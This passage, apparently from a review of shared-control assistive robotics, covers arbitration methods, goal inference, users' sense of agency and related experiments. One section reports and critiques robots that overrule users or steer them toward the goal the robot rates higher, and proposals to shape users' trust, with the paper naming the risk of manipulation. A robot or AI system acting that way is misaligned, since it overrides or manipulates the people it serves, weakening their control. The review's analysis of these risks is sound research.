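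Students mostly preferred the faster setting. When the task was easy and the robot's prediction was correct, however, they were split, and some preferred the timid setting even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. A few didn't notice that the aggressive robot had taken over and simply followed its movement. In the journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that arbitration should depend on the software's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user. Another option is to let the user set α.

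The experiment also showed that students steered less precisely under the aggressive setting, which made it harder to predict their goals from their steering. This is a mild form of the adaptation that Aronson and Short found in their bubble-popping game.

The user also can't see the software's probabilities. Students told Dragan and Srinivasa that they liked being helped when they could see that the robot had guessed their goal correctly. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses the same problem. If the software has worked out that the user wants the tissues but the user can't tell, they will keep steering when they could stop. The paper proposes that the robot make its guess obvious by heading clearly towards the tissues, so that the user can relax or correct it.

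Averaging two commands can also make them cancel. If the user pushes left at 10 centimetres per second and the software pushes right at the same speed, the hand stops at α = 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always find another command that gets it moving again, unless the software exactly cancels every command or takes full control and stands still. This guarantee is fairly weak because the new movement may not be useful. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues still list deadlock among the risks of blending when the software is unsure what the user intends.

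### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that waits until it is confident of the user's goal can take a long time to start helping. Javdani and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call this design "predict-then-act" and argue that much of the delay is unnecessary. For example, if every bite of food is on the same plate, the fork has to approach the plate whichever bite the user wants, so the robot can help with that movement straight away.

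To make use of this, they treat shared control as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden and the planner has only clues to it. Here, the user's goal is hidden and the user's commands are the clues. The best solution is the policy with the lowest expected cost, given everything the robot might learn later and how it would respond. Computing this policy exactly is too slow for an arm that has to react in a fraction of a second.

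Their approximation, known as QMDP or hindsight optimisation, pretends that the user will reveal the goal right after the robot's next action. The software works out, for each goal, what it would cost to finish the task after a given action if that were the goal. It then weights these costs by the probabilities of the goals and takes the action with the lowest total:

a_robot = the action a that minimises Σ_g P(g)·C_g(x, u, a)

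In this formula, x is the arm's current position, u is the user's command, and C_g is the cost of getting from x to goal g. There is no threshold. When an action is good for several goals, its benefit for each one counts.

The software maximises the cosine scores from the example, so the best direction is the average of the directions to the two cups, weighted by their probabilities. Before the user touches the joystick, that direction is straight ahead, which brings the hand closer to both cups. After one command it is 31° to the right, and after two it is 42°.

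| | After one command | After two commands |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right cup | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Blending towards the likeliest goal, α = 0.5 | 37.5° | 37.5° |
| Expected-value assistance alone | 31° | 42° |
| The same assistance added to the user's command | 31° | 36° |

The last row assumes that the software pushes harder as it becomes more certain, at 83% of the user's speed when its certainty is 0.80 and at 95% when it is 0.94. After one command, the expected-value method pushes almost exactly toward the bottle, but only by luck. The software is choosing a direction between two cups, and that direction happens to point at the bottle, which isn't on its list of goals. As it becomes more certain of the right cup, it pushes more directly toward that cup and pulls the hand away from the bottle, much as blending does.

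A robot that plans as if it will soon know the goal has no reason to do anything to find out what it is, such as moving to a spot where the user's next command would be more informative. In the assistance games described earlier, by contrast, the players may give up something now to inform each other. Javdani and colleagues think this limitation matters little in teleoperation, because the user's constant commands provide information without the robot having to seek it. That is reasonable for a joystick in steady use, but less so for someone who can manage only one switch press every few seconds.

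They compared the two designs, policy blending and the expected-cost method, in two experiments. In the first, ten people used both designs to steer a robot arm to objects on a table and grasp them. The participants were faster and gave less input with the expected-cost method. They still tended to prefer blending, but this preference wasn't statistically significant. Ten people is a small group but typical of the field, since ten was also the median among the studies with more than a couple of participants that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed.

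The second experiment used a task closer to what an assistive arm is for. In it, 23 able-bodied people used a joystick to guide a fork on a robot arm to a piece of food on a plate. Each tried direct teleoperation, blending, the expected-cost method and full autonomy. The blending system helped only once its confidence that the user wanted a particular bite passed a threshold. This took 29.4 seconds, so the system helped only 31% of the time. For the rest, participants were in effect using direct teleoperation.

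This is good evidence that predict-then-act can waste most of a task, but the 31% figure comes from one threshold, one user model and one plate of closely spaced food. A lower threshold would have brought help sooner but made it wrong more often. Better evidence about the goal would also have brought help sooner. Because the bites were close together, the commands for reaching one are nearly the same as those for reaching another until the last few centimetres. Hedging also helps most in this situation, because a movement towards one bite is mostly a movement towards the others. If the user had been choosing between a plate on the left and a cupboard on the right, the robot could have done less before it knew the goal.

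### When two safe commands make an unsafe one

If a vase is straight ahead of the robot's hand, the user might steer 30° to the left of it while the software plans a path 30° to the right. Either path would be safe, but blending the two commands equally (α = 0.5) sends the hand into the vase.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, raised this objection against blending in general. Adjusting α doesn't help much, because a high α overrides the user's safe choice and a low α leaves them without assistance. In Trautman's view, the error comes earlier, when the software commits to a single best path before taking the user's into account. The software had probably also found a path to the left, but rejected it because it was a few centimetres longer.

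Trautman's alternative keeps all the plausible paths for both the robot and the user, and looks for the most probable combination. A combination is more probable if the robot's path is safe, efficient and close to the path the user seems to be taking. In the vase example, the method strongly favors the left path, which is slightly worse on its own but agrees with the user's path far better. Trautman proved that blending is a special case of this method, in which the user and the robot each have only one plausible path. When either has more than one, blending is in general suboptimal on the combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user.

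A second complaint is that systems like Dragan and Srinivasa's count the same evidence twice, because they use the joystick command to infer the goal and then use it again in the average. The complaint is valid if the average is meant to estimate what the user wants. But the user's share of the command also leaves the user partly in charge, and having already used the command as evidence is no reason to give it less weight for that purpose.

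It is harder to say how much the main objection matters in practice. The proof shows that blending falls short of the best solution, but not how often or by how much, and Trautman acknowledged that the 2015 paper contained no experiments. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), which Trautman co-wrote, provides some support. In its trial, the probabilistic method was safer than blending, particularly for novice drivers. Wheelchairs are a favourable case for that method because driving through a room full of obstacles involves repeatedly choosing which side of an obstacle to pass, a choice that a robot arm reaching across a nearly empty table seldom has to make.

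Blending can be combined with a safeguard that ignores any command that would lead to a collision. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, accepts that this works in simple cases, but gives an example where the safeguard discards a good command because it lacks information the operator has. A robot is in a hallway behind a crowd waiting for a lift. Its operator hears the lift coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard detects only the people in the way, so it ignores the command and sends the robot round the edge, where the crowd traps it on its way into the lift.

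The example is only a thought experiment, and putting safety first is defensible when the obstacle is a person. Loke and colleagues have since built a wheelchair controller that follows, and improves on, the principle Trautman criticises. It infers no goal and passes the driver's command through unchanged unless the wheelchair's sensors indicate danger. When it steps in, it considers 21 directions within a 120° arc around the one the driver chose and picks a safe one close to it. The driver in the hallway would still not get through the crowd, but could press a button to switch the assistance off.

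Javdani and colleagues instead attribute the problem to computing the two commands separately. Their software sees the user's action before choosing its own, and evaluates the combined effect of the two. If the user is heading left of the vase, a push to the right would send the combined movement into the vase, so the software pushes left or doesn't intervene. This meets the objection in principle, provided that the software's cost function accounts for the vase. In their teleoperation experiments, the cost function was based on the distance to the target, so the results don't show how well the method works among obstacles.

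It also matters that the software minimises the average cost instead of averaging the actions. The two methods gave the same result in the example with two cups, but they give different results if there is a vase between the cups. Suppose the best path to the left cup passes to the left of the vase and the best path to the right cup passes to the right. If both cups are equally likely, the average of the two movements goes into the vase before the user has done anything. Going straight ahead has a high average cost, though, because it is a bad move whichever cup the user wants.

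The 2026 version of the standard pipeline uses a policy learned from demonstrations to compute a command for each goal. It averages these commands, weighted by the goals' probabilities, and blends the result with the user's command by an α that depends on confidence. Like Javdani and colleagues' method, it can therefore help before the goal is clear, but Trautman's objection applies both when it combines the commands for different goals and when it blends in the user's command.

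### Setting the weight by uncertainty

Recent work has mostly kept the five steps and tried to connect them better. A system that passes only the most likely goal to the arbitration step treats odds of 51 to 49 the same as odds of 99 to 1, unless it has a separate measure of confidence. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) introduces BRACE, which gives the arbitration step the probabilities of all the goals. BRACE also trains the arbitration and inference steps together, using errors in the final movement to improve how it infers the user's goal. The benefit was largest in complex scenes where the goal was ambiguous.

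A controller published in October 2026 takes a more transparent route. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, set the level of autonomy by the entropy of the goal probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ_g P(g)·log P(g)

Dividing H by its largest possible value, log n for n goals, gives a number Ĥ between 0 and 1. It is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and approaches 0 as one of them becomes certain. The controller then looks for the position p of the hand that minimises

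Ĥ·‖p − p_user‖² + (1 − Ĥ)·Σ_g P(g)·‖p − g‖²

The first term is the squared distance from where the user is steering the hand, and the second is the average squared distance from the goals. Without further limits, the solution is a weighted average of the user's position and the goals' average position. This is the arbitration formula applied to positions, with a weight of α = 1 − Ĥ on the goals. Unlike that formula, the controller plans ten steps ahead and limits the hand's speed and how close it may come to an obstacle. These limits apply to the combined movement, so averaging can't steer the hand into a vase that the controller knows about.

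Genua and colleagues tested the controller at Amazon with 20 people (average age 22). Participants watched through the robot's camera and used a game controller to pick three items, in a set order, out of a container holding six possible targets. An eye tracker on the monitor recorded where they looked, and the software used both gaze and joystick input as evidence about the goal. The study compared the controller with two other systems. A-MPC pulled the robot's hand towards all the items according to their distance. B-MPC left everything to the user until the hand was close to a target specified in advance, and then took over.

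| | Entropy-based controller | B-MPC | A-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Distance travelled by the hand | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (summed over time) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

Compared with the better of the two, the new controller cut the time by 61%, the distance by 44% and the input by 60%. Participants felt about equally in control with both, although the average level of autonomy was 0.68 with the new controller and 0.23 with B-MPC.

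The gains are large, but it isn't clear how much of them is due to entropy. Neither comparison system used the participants' gaze, and people tend to look at what they are about to pick up. Genua and colleagues plan to test the controller without gaze data. B-MPC also gave no help until the hand was near the target, so almost any system that started earlier would have had an advantage. A fairer comparison would have been with the expected-cost method using the same gaze data. The participants were young people with good control of both hands doing warehouse work, and some of their speed may not carry over to someone operating a head switch.

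Using gaze, the software took an average of 2.6 seconds to become 90% confident of the target, out of 4.4 seconds per item. This was much faster than the 29.4 seconds that the fork needed in the feeding experiment. But a system that waited for 90% confidence would still have missed more than half of the movement, so there is still a case for helping before the software is that confident.

Entropy cannot show that the user's goal is missing from the software's list, as the bottle is, because Ĥ only measures how evenly the probability is spread across the listed goals. After one command towards the bottle, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, Ĥ is 0.71 and α is 0.29. α rises to 0.69 after the second command and 0.89 after the third. By then the software has almost complete control and is steering towards a cup, although the user has pushed the joystick towards the bottle three times.

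*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tries to avoid a fixed list of goals by using a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses and updates them as evidence comes in. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred this system to the alternatives, and the twelfth preferred direct teleoperation. Participants complained that one of the other assistance systems often resisted their inputs, and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal.

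## What happens when the robot pursues the wrong goal?

By the third push towards the bottle, software that can recognise only the two cups as goals has almost complete control of the hand. The user can still push the joystick another way, but whether that helps depends on how the software adds up its evidence and how much of the motion it controls.

In their control-theoretic paper, Aronson and Short treat the assistance as part of the machine the user is driving and study how that machine responds to its controls. Most researchers of shared control instead study how well the software predicts the user's goal, which requires assumptions about how people steer.

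### Changing one's mind

Bayes' rule multiplies a goal's probability by how well each new command fits it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For any one goal, let ℓ_t be the logarithm of its probability after command t, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and let v_t be how well that command fits the goal. Then

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + v_t

Engineers call a system that adds up its inputs this way an integrator. Old evidence does not fade, so only an equal amount of opposing evidence can cancel it.

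Suppose there are two cups, A and B, and each command towards one of them shifts the log-odds by 0.5 in its favour. After 20 commands towards A, the log-odds are 10, or about 22,000 to 1. The user now sees that A is dirty and steers towards B. They need 20 commands towards B, as many as they gave towards A, just to get back to even odds.

A's probability had already reached 0.993 after ten commands, so the next ten could raise it by less than 0.01. But those extra commands doubled the number needed to undo A's lead, and the user could not have known this from the arm's motion.

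If the user's goal really were fixed, adding up all the evidence would be correct. To allow for people who change their minds, Aronson and Short propose a decay factor k, slightly below one, which shrinks the old total at every step:

ℓ_t = k·ℓ_{t−1} + v_t

With k = 0.9, the log-odds after 20 commands towards A are 4.4 instead of 10, and B becomes more likely than A at about the sixth command towards B.

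| Commands towards B | Probability of A, no decay | Probability of A, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | >0.999 | 0.99 |
| 3 | >0.999 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Seven commands would be enough however long the user had been steering towards A, because with decay the log-odds cannot exceed 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

The same ceiling is a problem for people whose commands are noisy. If a tremor reduces the average shift to 0.1 per command, the log-odds level off at 1, a probability of 0.73, and a system that helps only at 0.8 or higher will rarely help. Without decay, 40 such commands would have raised the probability to 0.98. Evidence also fades while the user rests if the software keeps updating. A sensible k therefore depends on the user.

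*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses a simpler precaution, capping every goal's probability at 0.95. If there are two goals and each command shifts the log-odds by 0.5, the cap also lets the user make the less probable goal the more probable one in about six commands. The evidence from earlier commands doesn't fade when the user releases the controls.

### Places the user can't reach

When the software controls all of the motion (α = 1) and the joystick only supplies evidence about the user's goal, the software chooses the action with the highest average score across the listed goals, weighted by their probabilities. The user's commands can change only those probabilities.

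An action is dominated if some other action is at least as good for every listed goal and better for at least one. As long as every goal has a nonzero probability, the other action has a higher average score, so the software never chooses the dominated one. The remaining actions form the Pareto frontier. They are the best compromises among the listed goals, and the user can't make the robot do anything else.

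With one cup 45° to the left and another 45° to the right, the frontier consists of the directions between them. Moving 60° to the right scores 0.97 for the right cup and −0.26 for the left one. Heading straight for the right cup scores higher for both, at 1 for the right cup and 0 for the left, so no sequence of commands will make the hand move at 60°.

The robot also cannot back away, because backing away scores −0.71 for both cups and going straight ahead scores 0.71. Nor will it stop, because stopping scores only 0 for both. If a child reaches between the cups and the user pulls the joystick straight back, the command fits both cups equally badly, so the probabilities don't change and the hand keeps going. The designer has to provide a separate way to stop, as Collier and colleagues did with an arm that halts when the user lets go.

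The assistance similarly limits where the hand can end up. The convex hull of a set of goals is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, so for three cups it is a triangle. Aronson and Short show that in free space, where the best move towards each goal is a straight line, the assistance drives the hand into the hull and keeps it there.

To see why it stays, note that the software's move is a mixture of moves towards the goals. A small step from position x therefore leads to

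x_new = (1 − Σ_g w_g)·x + Σ_g w_g·g

where the weights w_g are small and never negative. This is an average of the hand's position and the goals' positions, and an average of points inside the rubber band is also inside it. If the hand starts outside, draw a line between it and the band, at right angles to the shortest path between them. Every goal is on the far side of that line, so every mixture of moves towards the goals brings the hand closer.

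The hand therefore cannot reach a napkin outside the triangle of cups, and it can reach one inside only indirectly. If the software minimises squared distance, the hand settles at the average position of the cups, weighted by their probabilities. With two cups 40 centimetres apart and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, that is 10 centimetres from the likelier one. The joystick moves this set point, and the hand follows. Aronson and Short compare the arrangement to cruise control, in which the driver adjusts a target speed and the car maintains it. However, the user cannot see the robot's set point the way a driver can see the target speed.

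*Legible Shared Autonomy* tested whether users could tell from motion alone which goal the system had inferred. Twenty people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets, and halfway through, the program paused and asked them which target it had inferred. With standard assistance, participants were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When the program exaggerated the dot's path to make the inferred target obvious, they were right in 96% to 99% of trials. On a real robot arm, exaggerated motion reduced users' input by 27% but made the task 12% slower.

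The experiments did not test software that assigned high confidence to the wrong object, and the paper acknowledges that obvious, forceful motion towards that object could be harder for the user to ignore. In this system, the robot also takes full control when the user releases the stick, so a user who lets go to stop the arm would instead send it on to the wrong object.

Most arms leave the user some share of the motion, so these limits are less strict. If both commands have the same top speed and α is the assistance's share of the motion, a user pushing directly against the assistance moves the hand away from the goals at 1 − 2α times that speed. The hand moves at half speed when α = 0.25 and stops when α = 0.5. If a system raises α with its confidence, the user becomes less able to move away from a wrong goal as the system's confidence in that goal grows.

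### How people cope with wrong assistance

People can often overcome assistance that pulls the wrong way, at least in simple tasks. In their public study, Aronson and Short put a robot arm in a university walkway with two cups of sweets on a table. They gave the software three false goals in a triangle around the cups. Thirty people, nearly all students, steered the hand over a cup against this pull and pressed a button to lower the gripper. Each had four tries at α = 0.5 and then four more at a difficulty that depended on their results.

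| Tries | α | Arm speed | Successes | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four (all 30 people) | 0.5 | normal | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
| Next four, after 0 or 1 success (16 people) | 0.2 | half | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
| Next four, after 2 successes (9 people) | 0.5 | normal | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
| Next four, after 3 or 4 successes (5 people) | 0.8 | 1.5 times | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

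Everyone succeeded at least once. But nobody used the arm without the false assistance, so the study can't show how much harm the assistance did. The jump to 95% is also hard to interpret because the arm slowed down when α fell.

The layout also helped the participants. The cups were inside the triangle formed by the false goals, where the hand can come to rest. Several people found a spot above the cup where the arm would hover by itself before they lowered the gripper. The analysis implies that if the cups had been well outside the triangle, nobody could have held the hand over them at α = 0.8.

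In the bubble game, many players stopped choosing their commands carefully when those commands had little effect. Each of the 24 players had one minute at each of α = 0, 0.5 and 1, with a spiked ball that could cross the window in under a second. They popped more bubbles at each higher level of assistance. But at α = 1, 18 players described following the robot's lead, compared with 2 under direct control, and 10 described pressing keys more or less at random. One described "mashing the arrow keys and it got everything".

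The software treated all of that mashing as evidence of which bubble the player wanted. Because any bubble was as good as another, the scores didn't drop. In a kitchen where the user wants one particular cup, random commands would take the hand to an arbitrary cup.

Both experiments undermine what Aronson and Short call the stationarity assumption, that a command means the same with help as without it. Suppose there are cups at 45° to the left, straight ahead and 45° to the right, and the software is pulling towards the right one at α = 0.5. A user who wants the middle cup has to push 45° to the left to go straight. Interpreted as an unassisted command, this fits the left cup perfectly and the middle cup less well. With β = 2, four such commands multiply the odds of the left cup against the middle one by ten. Once the software switches to the left cup, the user has to push right. The software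 eventually settles on the middle cup, because it fits every command fairly well, but the robot's hand may swerve both ways first.

The software could instead score the combined motion, which in this example points straight at the middle cup. That works if the user understands the assistance well enough to compensate for it exactly, which a beginner doesn't. Some participants in the public study began by moving the arm around to see how it responded, so their first commands had no goal. The method is also circular, because the software would be adapting to a user who is adapting to it.

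### Noticing that no known goal fits

Software could avoid much of this trouble by recognising when no goal on its list explains what the user is doing. As the missing bottle example showed, it can't tell this from the goals' probabilities. Suppose the hand's path so far is a 25-centimetre detour for reaching one cup and a 32-centimetre detour for reaching the other. Neither cup explains the path well, but with β = 1 and cost measured in centimetres, the first is e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times as likely as the second, so the software gives it a probability of 0.999.

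Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, solve this by estimating β instead of fixing it. Each goal gets its own β, which is high if that goal explains the path well:

β_g = m·n / (2·(λ + detour_g))

Here n is the number of commands so far, m is the number of dimensions in each command, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate low. The software finds the most likely goal and sets α = 1 − 1/β_g, or α = 0 if β_g is below 1.

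After ten commands in three dimensions, with λ = 1, a detour of 2 centimetres gives β = 5 and α = 0.8. A detour of 25 centimetres gives β = 0.58 and α = 0, so the user keeps full control in the example with two poor explanations. When β is low for every goal, the robot can ask for demonstrations of the new task, use inverse reinforcement learning to learn a cost function from them, and add it to the list.

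Eleven people tested this method with a keyboard and a simulated JACO arm because the pandemic ruled out using a real robot. When the user's goal was on the robot's list of goals, the method performed about as well as policy blending. When it wasn't, users made smaller errors with less effort than under policy blending, and did about as well as with no assistance. After five demonstrations of a pouring task, the robot could assist with pouring too.

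Blending sometimes forced people to a listed goal and stopped them from pouring at all, yet it scored well on efficiency because the arm moved smoothly. On the unlisted tasks, participants rated all the methods poorly until the robot had learned what they were doing. Handing back control prevents harm but leaves the user to do the task unassisted.

The method's main weakness is that an unsteady hand can also cause a large detour. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an operator whose input is very noisy may appear to be pursuing a new goal when they are pursuing a listed one. A person who needs assistance because of a severe tremor could therefore lose it if the method mistakes the tremor for a new goal.

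The opposite error is likely when the missing goal is close to a listed one. Suppose the right-hand cup is 48 centimetres away and the hand has moved 20 centimetres towards the bottle, which is 15° to one side of the cup. Reaching the cup by this route adds only about 1 centimetre, so the movement still fits the cup very well. The simulated study had one unlisted location and one unlisted skill, too few to show how near a missing goal can be to a listed one before detection fails.

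*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* presents a method meant to include the bottle in the list from the start. A language model receives a description of the scene and repeatedly proposes goals, such as opening the oven. The software stops helping if the user's command points more than 90° away from the direction each listed goal would require. This crude test would also fail to detect that the bottle is missing from the list. The software also discards goals that the language model proposed only once, so unusual goals are the most likely to be missing.

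This system protects the user mainly by giving the software's commands little weight. The software starts to help only when a goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and even then its weight, α, is 0.1. A software command at right angles to the user's deflects the robot's hand by about 6°. Users took about as long to complete tasks as with direct teleoperation, but spent less of that time using the joystick. Casper, a rival system, performs the whole task once it has chosen a goal, so users had to override it whenever it chose the wrong one. Empowerment methods don't use a list of goals.

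### Robots that change the user's goal

In the cases so far, the robot had the wrong goal. Nikolaidis and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which the robot rates another goal above the user's and tries to get the user to switch. Their table-clearing robot, which estimates how willing the user is to adapt, received a reward of 11 for the bottle it rated higher and 10 for the user's choice. Each step of visible disagreement reduced the reward by up to 0.32. At that maximum penalty, the extra point outweighed three steps of disagreement but not four.

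The researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first and then made the other one the better choice. By the third and last trial, 9 of 16 people using the adaptive robot were steering towards the better bottle, while only 2 of 17 people using a robot that always followed the user ever changed goals. A third robot ignored the joystick and always took the better bottle, and people trusted it less than the adaptive one. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from trust in the robot that always followed the user, though a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better performance and comparable trust when people carried a table with a robot or had to get past a robot.

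The argument for robots that sometimes overrule their users is that users make mistakes. They may stack a heavy item on a fragile one, and a robot that helps them do this faster is of little use. But if the robot overrules them every time, they lose trust in it and may stop using it. A robot that adapts to each user keeps most of the benefit of overruling mistakes while giving way to people who insist.

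Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue further that a robot can't avoid influencing its user, because even doing nothing affects the user's trust, comfort and expectations. They propose that the robot should estimate this internal state and deliberately shape it, with one reward for progress on the task and another for the user's satisfaction. For example, it might slow down when a user's trust is wavering, to restore it. They argue that leaving this influence out of the model wouldn't remove it and would make it impossible to limit.

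They also name the main danger, "influential inseparability", meaning that a robot that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate them. They propose two safeguards for future work, limiting how fast the robot may change a user's trust and penalizing it for reducing the user's autonomy. In the supporting experiment, students were told to drive a robot well or badly, and onlookers' ratings of its competence closely followed those instructions (a correlation of 0.69). This shows that people notice bad driving, but it is weak evidence that a robot could manage a person's trust safely, or at all, over months.

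*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward than before and the human behaves differently as a result. This definition doesn't include the user's own interests, so it can cover both a robot that talks someone out of a bad grasp and one that pressures them until they give in.

The objection from user agency is that the robot reduces misalignment by changing the person. The cost formula for misalignment judges the robot's actions against a fixed standard, U_H. If the robot may also change U_H, it can reduce the cost to zero by getting the user to want what it was going to do anyway. Rewarding the robot for user satisfaction doesn't prevent this. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low expectations, but a robot could also lower a user's expectations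 in order to exceed them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a milder version, in which a therapy robot avoids difficult but necessary exercises because the user is happier without them.

The way the robot measures willingness to adapt could disadvantage people with motor impairments. The table-clearing robot concludes that users are adaptable if they stop pushing for their own bottle, but they may have stopped because they were tired, not because they were persuaded. Pushing back takes more effort for someone who controls the arm with a head switch, so the robot would tend to overrule the people who find it hardest to object. Someone carrying a table with a robot can physically block it by refusing to move, but someone using a joystick can only send input to the software. In simulation, even users who never gave in sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle, because the hand was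 almost there by the time the robot had recognised that they wouldn't change their minds.

The researchers warned participants that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. This warning is more open than the covert nudging Ghosh and colleagues criticise, but it doesn't tell users what the robot is trying to achieve. If users don't know the objective, that is enough to meet Ghosh and colleagues' definition of paternalism. Losing control may also harm users in ways the task reward doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues cite evidence linking a greater sense of control to better physical and psychological health in older adults.

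The argument that a robot should steer because users make mistakes is strongest when the robot has information the user lacks, such as that the left bottle is too heavy to lift. But the robot could show this warning on a screen and let the user decide. Steering does more than the warning only if the user has read it and still wants the left bottle, and steering is hardest to justify in that case.

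## Does more robot autonomy weaken the user's sense of control?

If a user reads the warning about the heavy bottle and still wants it, but the robot reaches for the other one, the user has lost control of the arm and will probably feel the loss. But people's sense of agency doesn't always match how much control they have. In studies of robot arms, users mostly feel less in control as the software does more, but in some simpler tasks on a computer screen, people feel more in control with help than without it. These results differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because feelings are hard to measure.

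### Measuring a feeling

The simplest way to measure people's sense of control is to have them rate how far they agree with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". These ratings record what people conclude about their control, which can depend on things other than how much control they had. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot past obstacles to a target that changed colour unpredictably. They succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue, so the steering was almost the same either way. People still reported more control after a success.

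The design of an experiment can also affect ratings. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them.

Intentional binding is used to measure the sense of control without asking people about it. People watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and press a key when they like, which produces a tone a quarter of a second later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They place the press later than when it produces no tone, and the tone earlier than when they didn't cause it, so the two seem closer together. The effect disappears if the press is involuntary.

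In 2012, Berberian and colleagues used intentional binding in a flight simulator. According to Wen and colleagues, people judged the gap between their last button press and the success message to be longer when the autopilot did more to avoid a collision. Asking about time makes it harder for people to give the answer they think the researcher expects. But the method needs a distinct action, a distinct result and a gap between them, whereas a joystick and a robot arm move together continuously. The measurements are also noisy, so researchers have to average many trials.

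Binding agrees with questionnaires in some studies but not in others, perhaps because binding reflects whether people think they caused an event. That belief is different from control, since users can be sure they caused a movement they didn't want.

According to the comparator model, the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. A match produces a sense of agency, and a mismatch weakens it.

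The model explains control of one's own body better than control of outside events. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment in which people stood still at a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and made hand movements. Those who heard an instruction before each movement reported some control over the helper's hands, although they had made no movement of their own from which to predict a result.

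### Five levels of help

Collier and colleagues used a seven-joint robot arm to measure how autonomy affects users' sense of control. In the first part of the study, 24 people steered the arm's hand to a point in front of a small can of tomato paste. Each person did this at five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) in random order and then rated four statements about control on a five-point scale.

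Scores on all four statements fell as α rose, mostly in the middle of the range. The differences between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not significant, but every other pair of values differed significantly on every statement. A small amount of help therefore had little effect on users' sense of agency, though it also did little to shorten the hand's path.

Across the 120 trials, people who felt more in control tended to have taken longer routes, with a correlation of 0.52 between sense of agency and path length. Collier and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between sense of agency and performance. But the correlation pools all five values of α, which affects both measures. The software always had the right goal and headed straight for it, so a higher α was almost certain to shorten the path. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people who feel more in control steer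 worse at any given α. In some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency score was still above neutral.

The procedure may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants did the trials in pairs, and after each pair they had to say which trial had more assistance and rate their control in the later one. This drew their attention to the level of assistance, which the researchers were varying. On average, participants judged three of the five pairs correctly. Most missed a difference of 0.1 in α, but correct answers outnumbered wrong ones once the difference reached 0.2.

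In the other part of the study, the same people set α themselves with a dial they could turn at any time. They picked up a water bottle and a golf ball on a tee, in eight trials each, or 192 in all. In 53.6% of trials the average α was close to 0.5, in 20.3% it was around 1, and in 4.7% it was exactly 0.

This is weak evidence that people want to share control equally, because the dial started at 0.5 in every trial. α never changed during the movement in two-thirds of trials, and it changed by a noticeable amount in only 15.6%. Collier and colleagues suggest that turning a dial while steering may have been too much effort.

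The two extremes of the scale are more informative because they were equally far from the starting point. Participants chose almost full autonomy about four times as often as direct teleoperation, even though agency scores had been lowest near full autonomy. They may have accepted feeling somewhat less in control in exchange for an easier task. They could also still control the arm's speed and stop it.

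### The disagreement angle

A robot that adjusts its help to protect the user's sense of agency can't stop to hand out a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues propose an estimate that the software can compute while the arm is moving:

θ_d = atan2(|a_out × a_user|, a_out · a_user)

This is the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the robot's hand moved. When the user pushes forward and the software steers left, the angle grows with α and reaches 90° at α = 1. When both steer toward the same cup along the same line, the angle is zero at every α. The angle therefore shows whether the software is overriding the user's command or matching it, which α alone cannot show.

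In the experiment, large average angles occurred in trials with agency scores below neutral. Most of those trials also had a high α, so the result doesn't show that the angle predicts users' sense of control better than α does.

The angle is based on the comparator model and the assumption that users expect the hand to go exactly where they push. A user with a tremor might prefer that it didn't. Software that filters out unintended movements could produce large angles for that user, so the angle could overstate the loss of control. It could also understate it. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students followed the robot's movement after it had taken over, which would have kept the angle small although they controlled very little. Collier and colleagues present the angle as a measure of only one component of the sense of agency.

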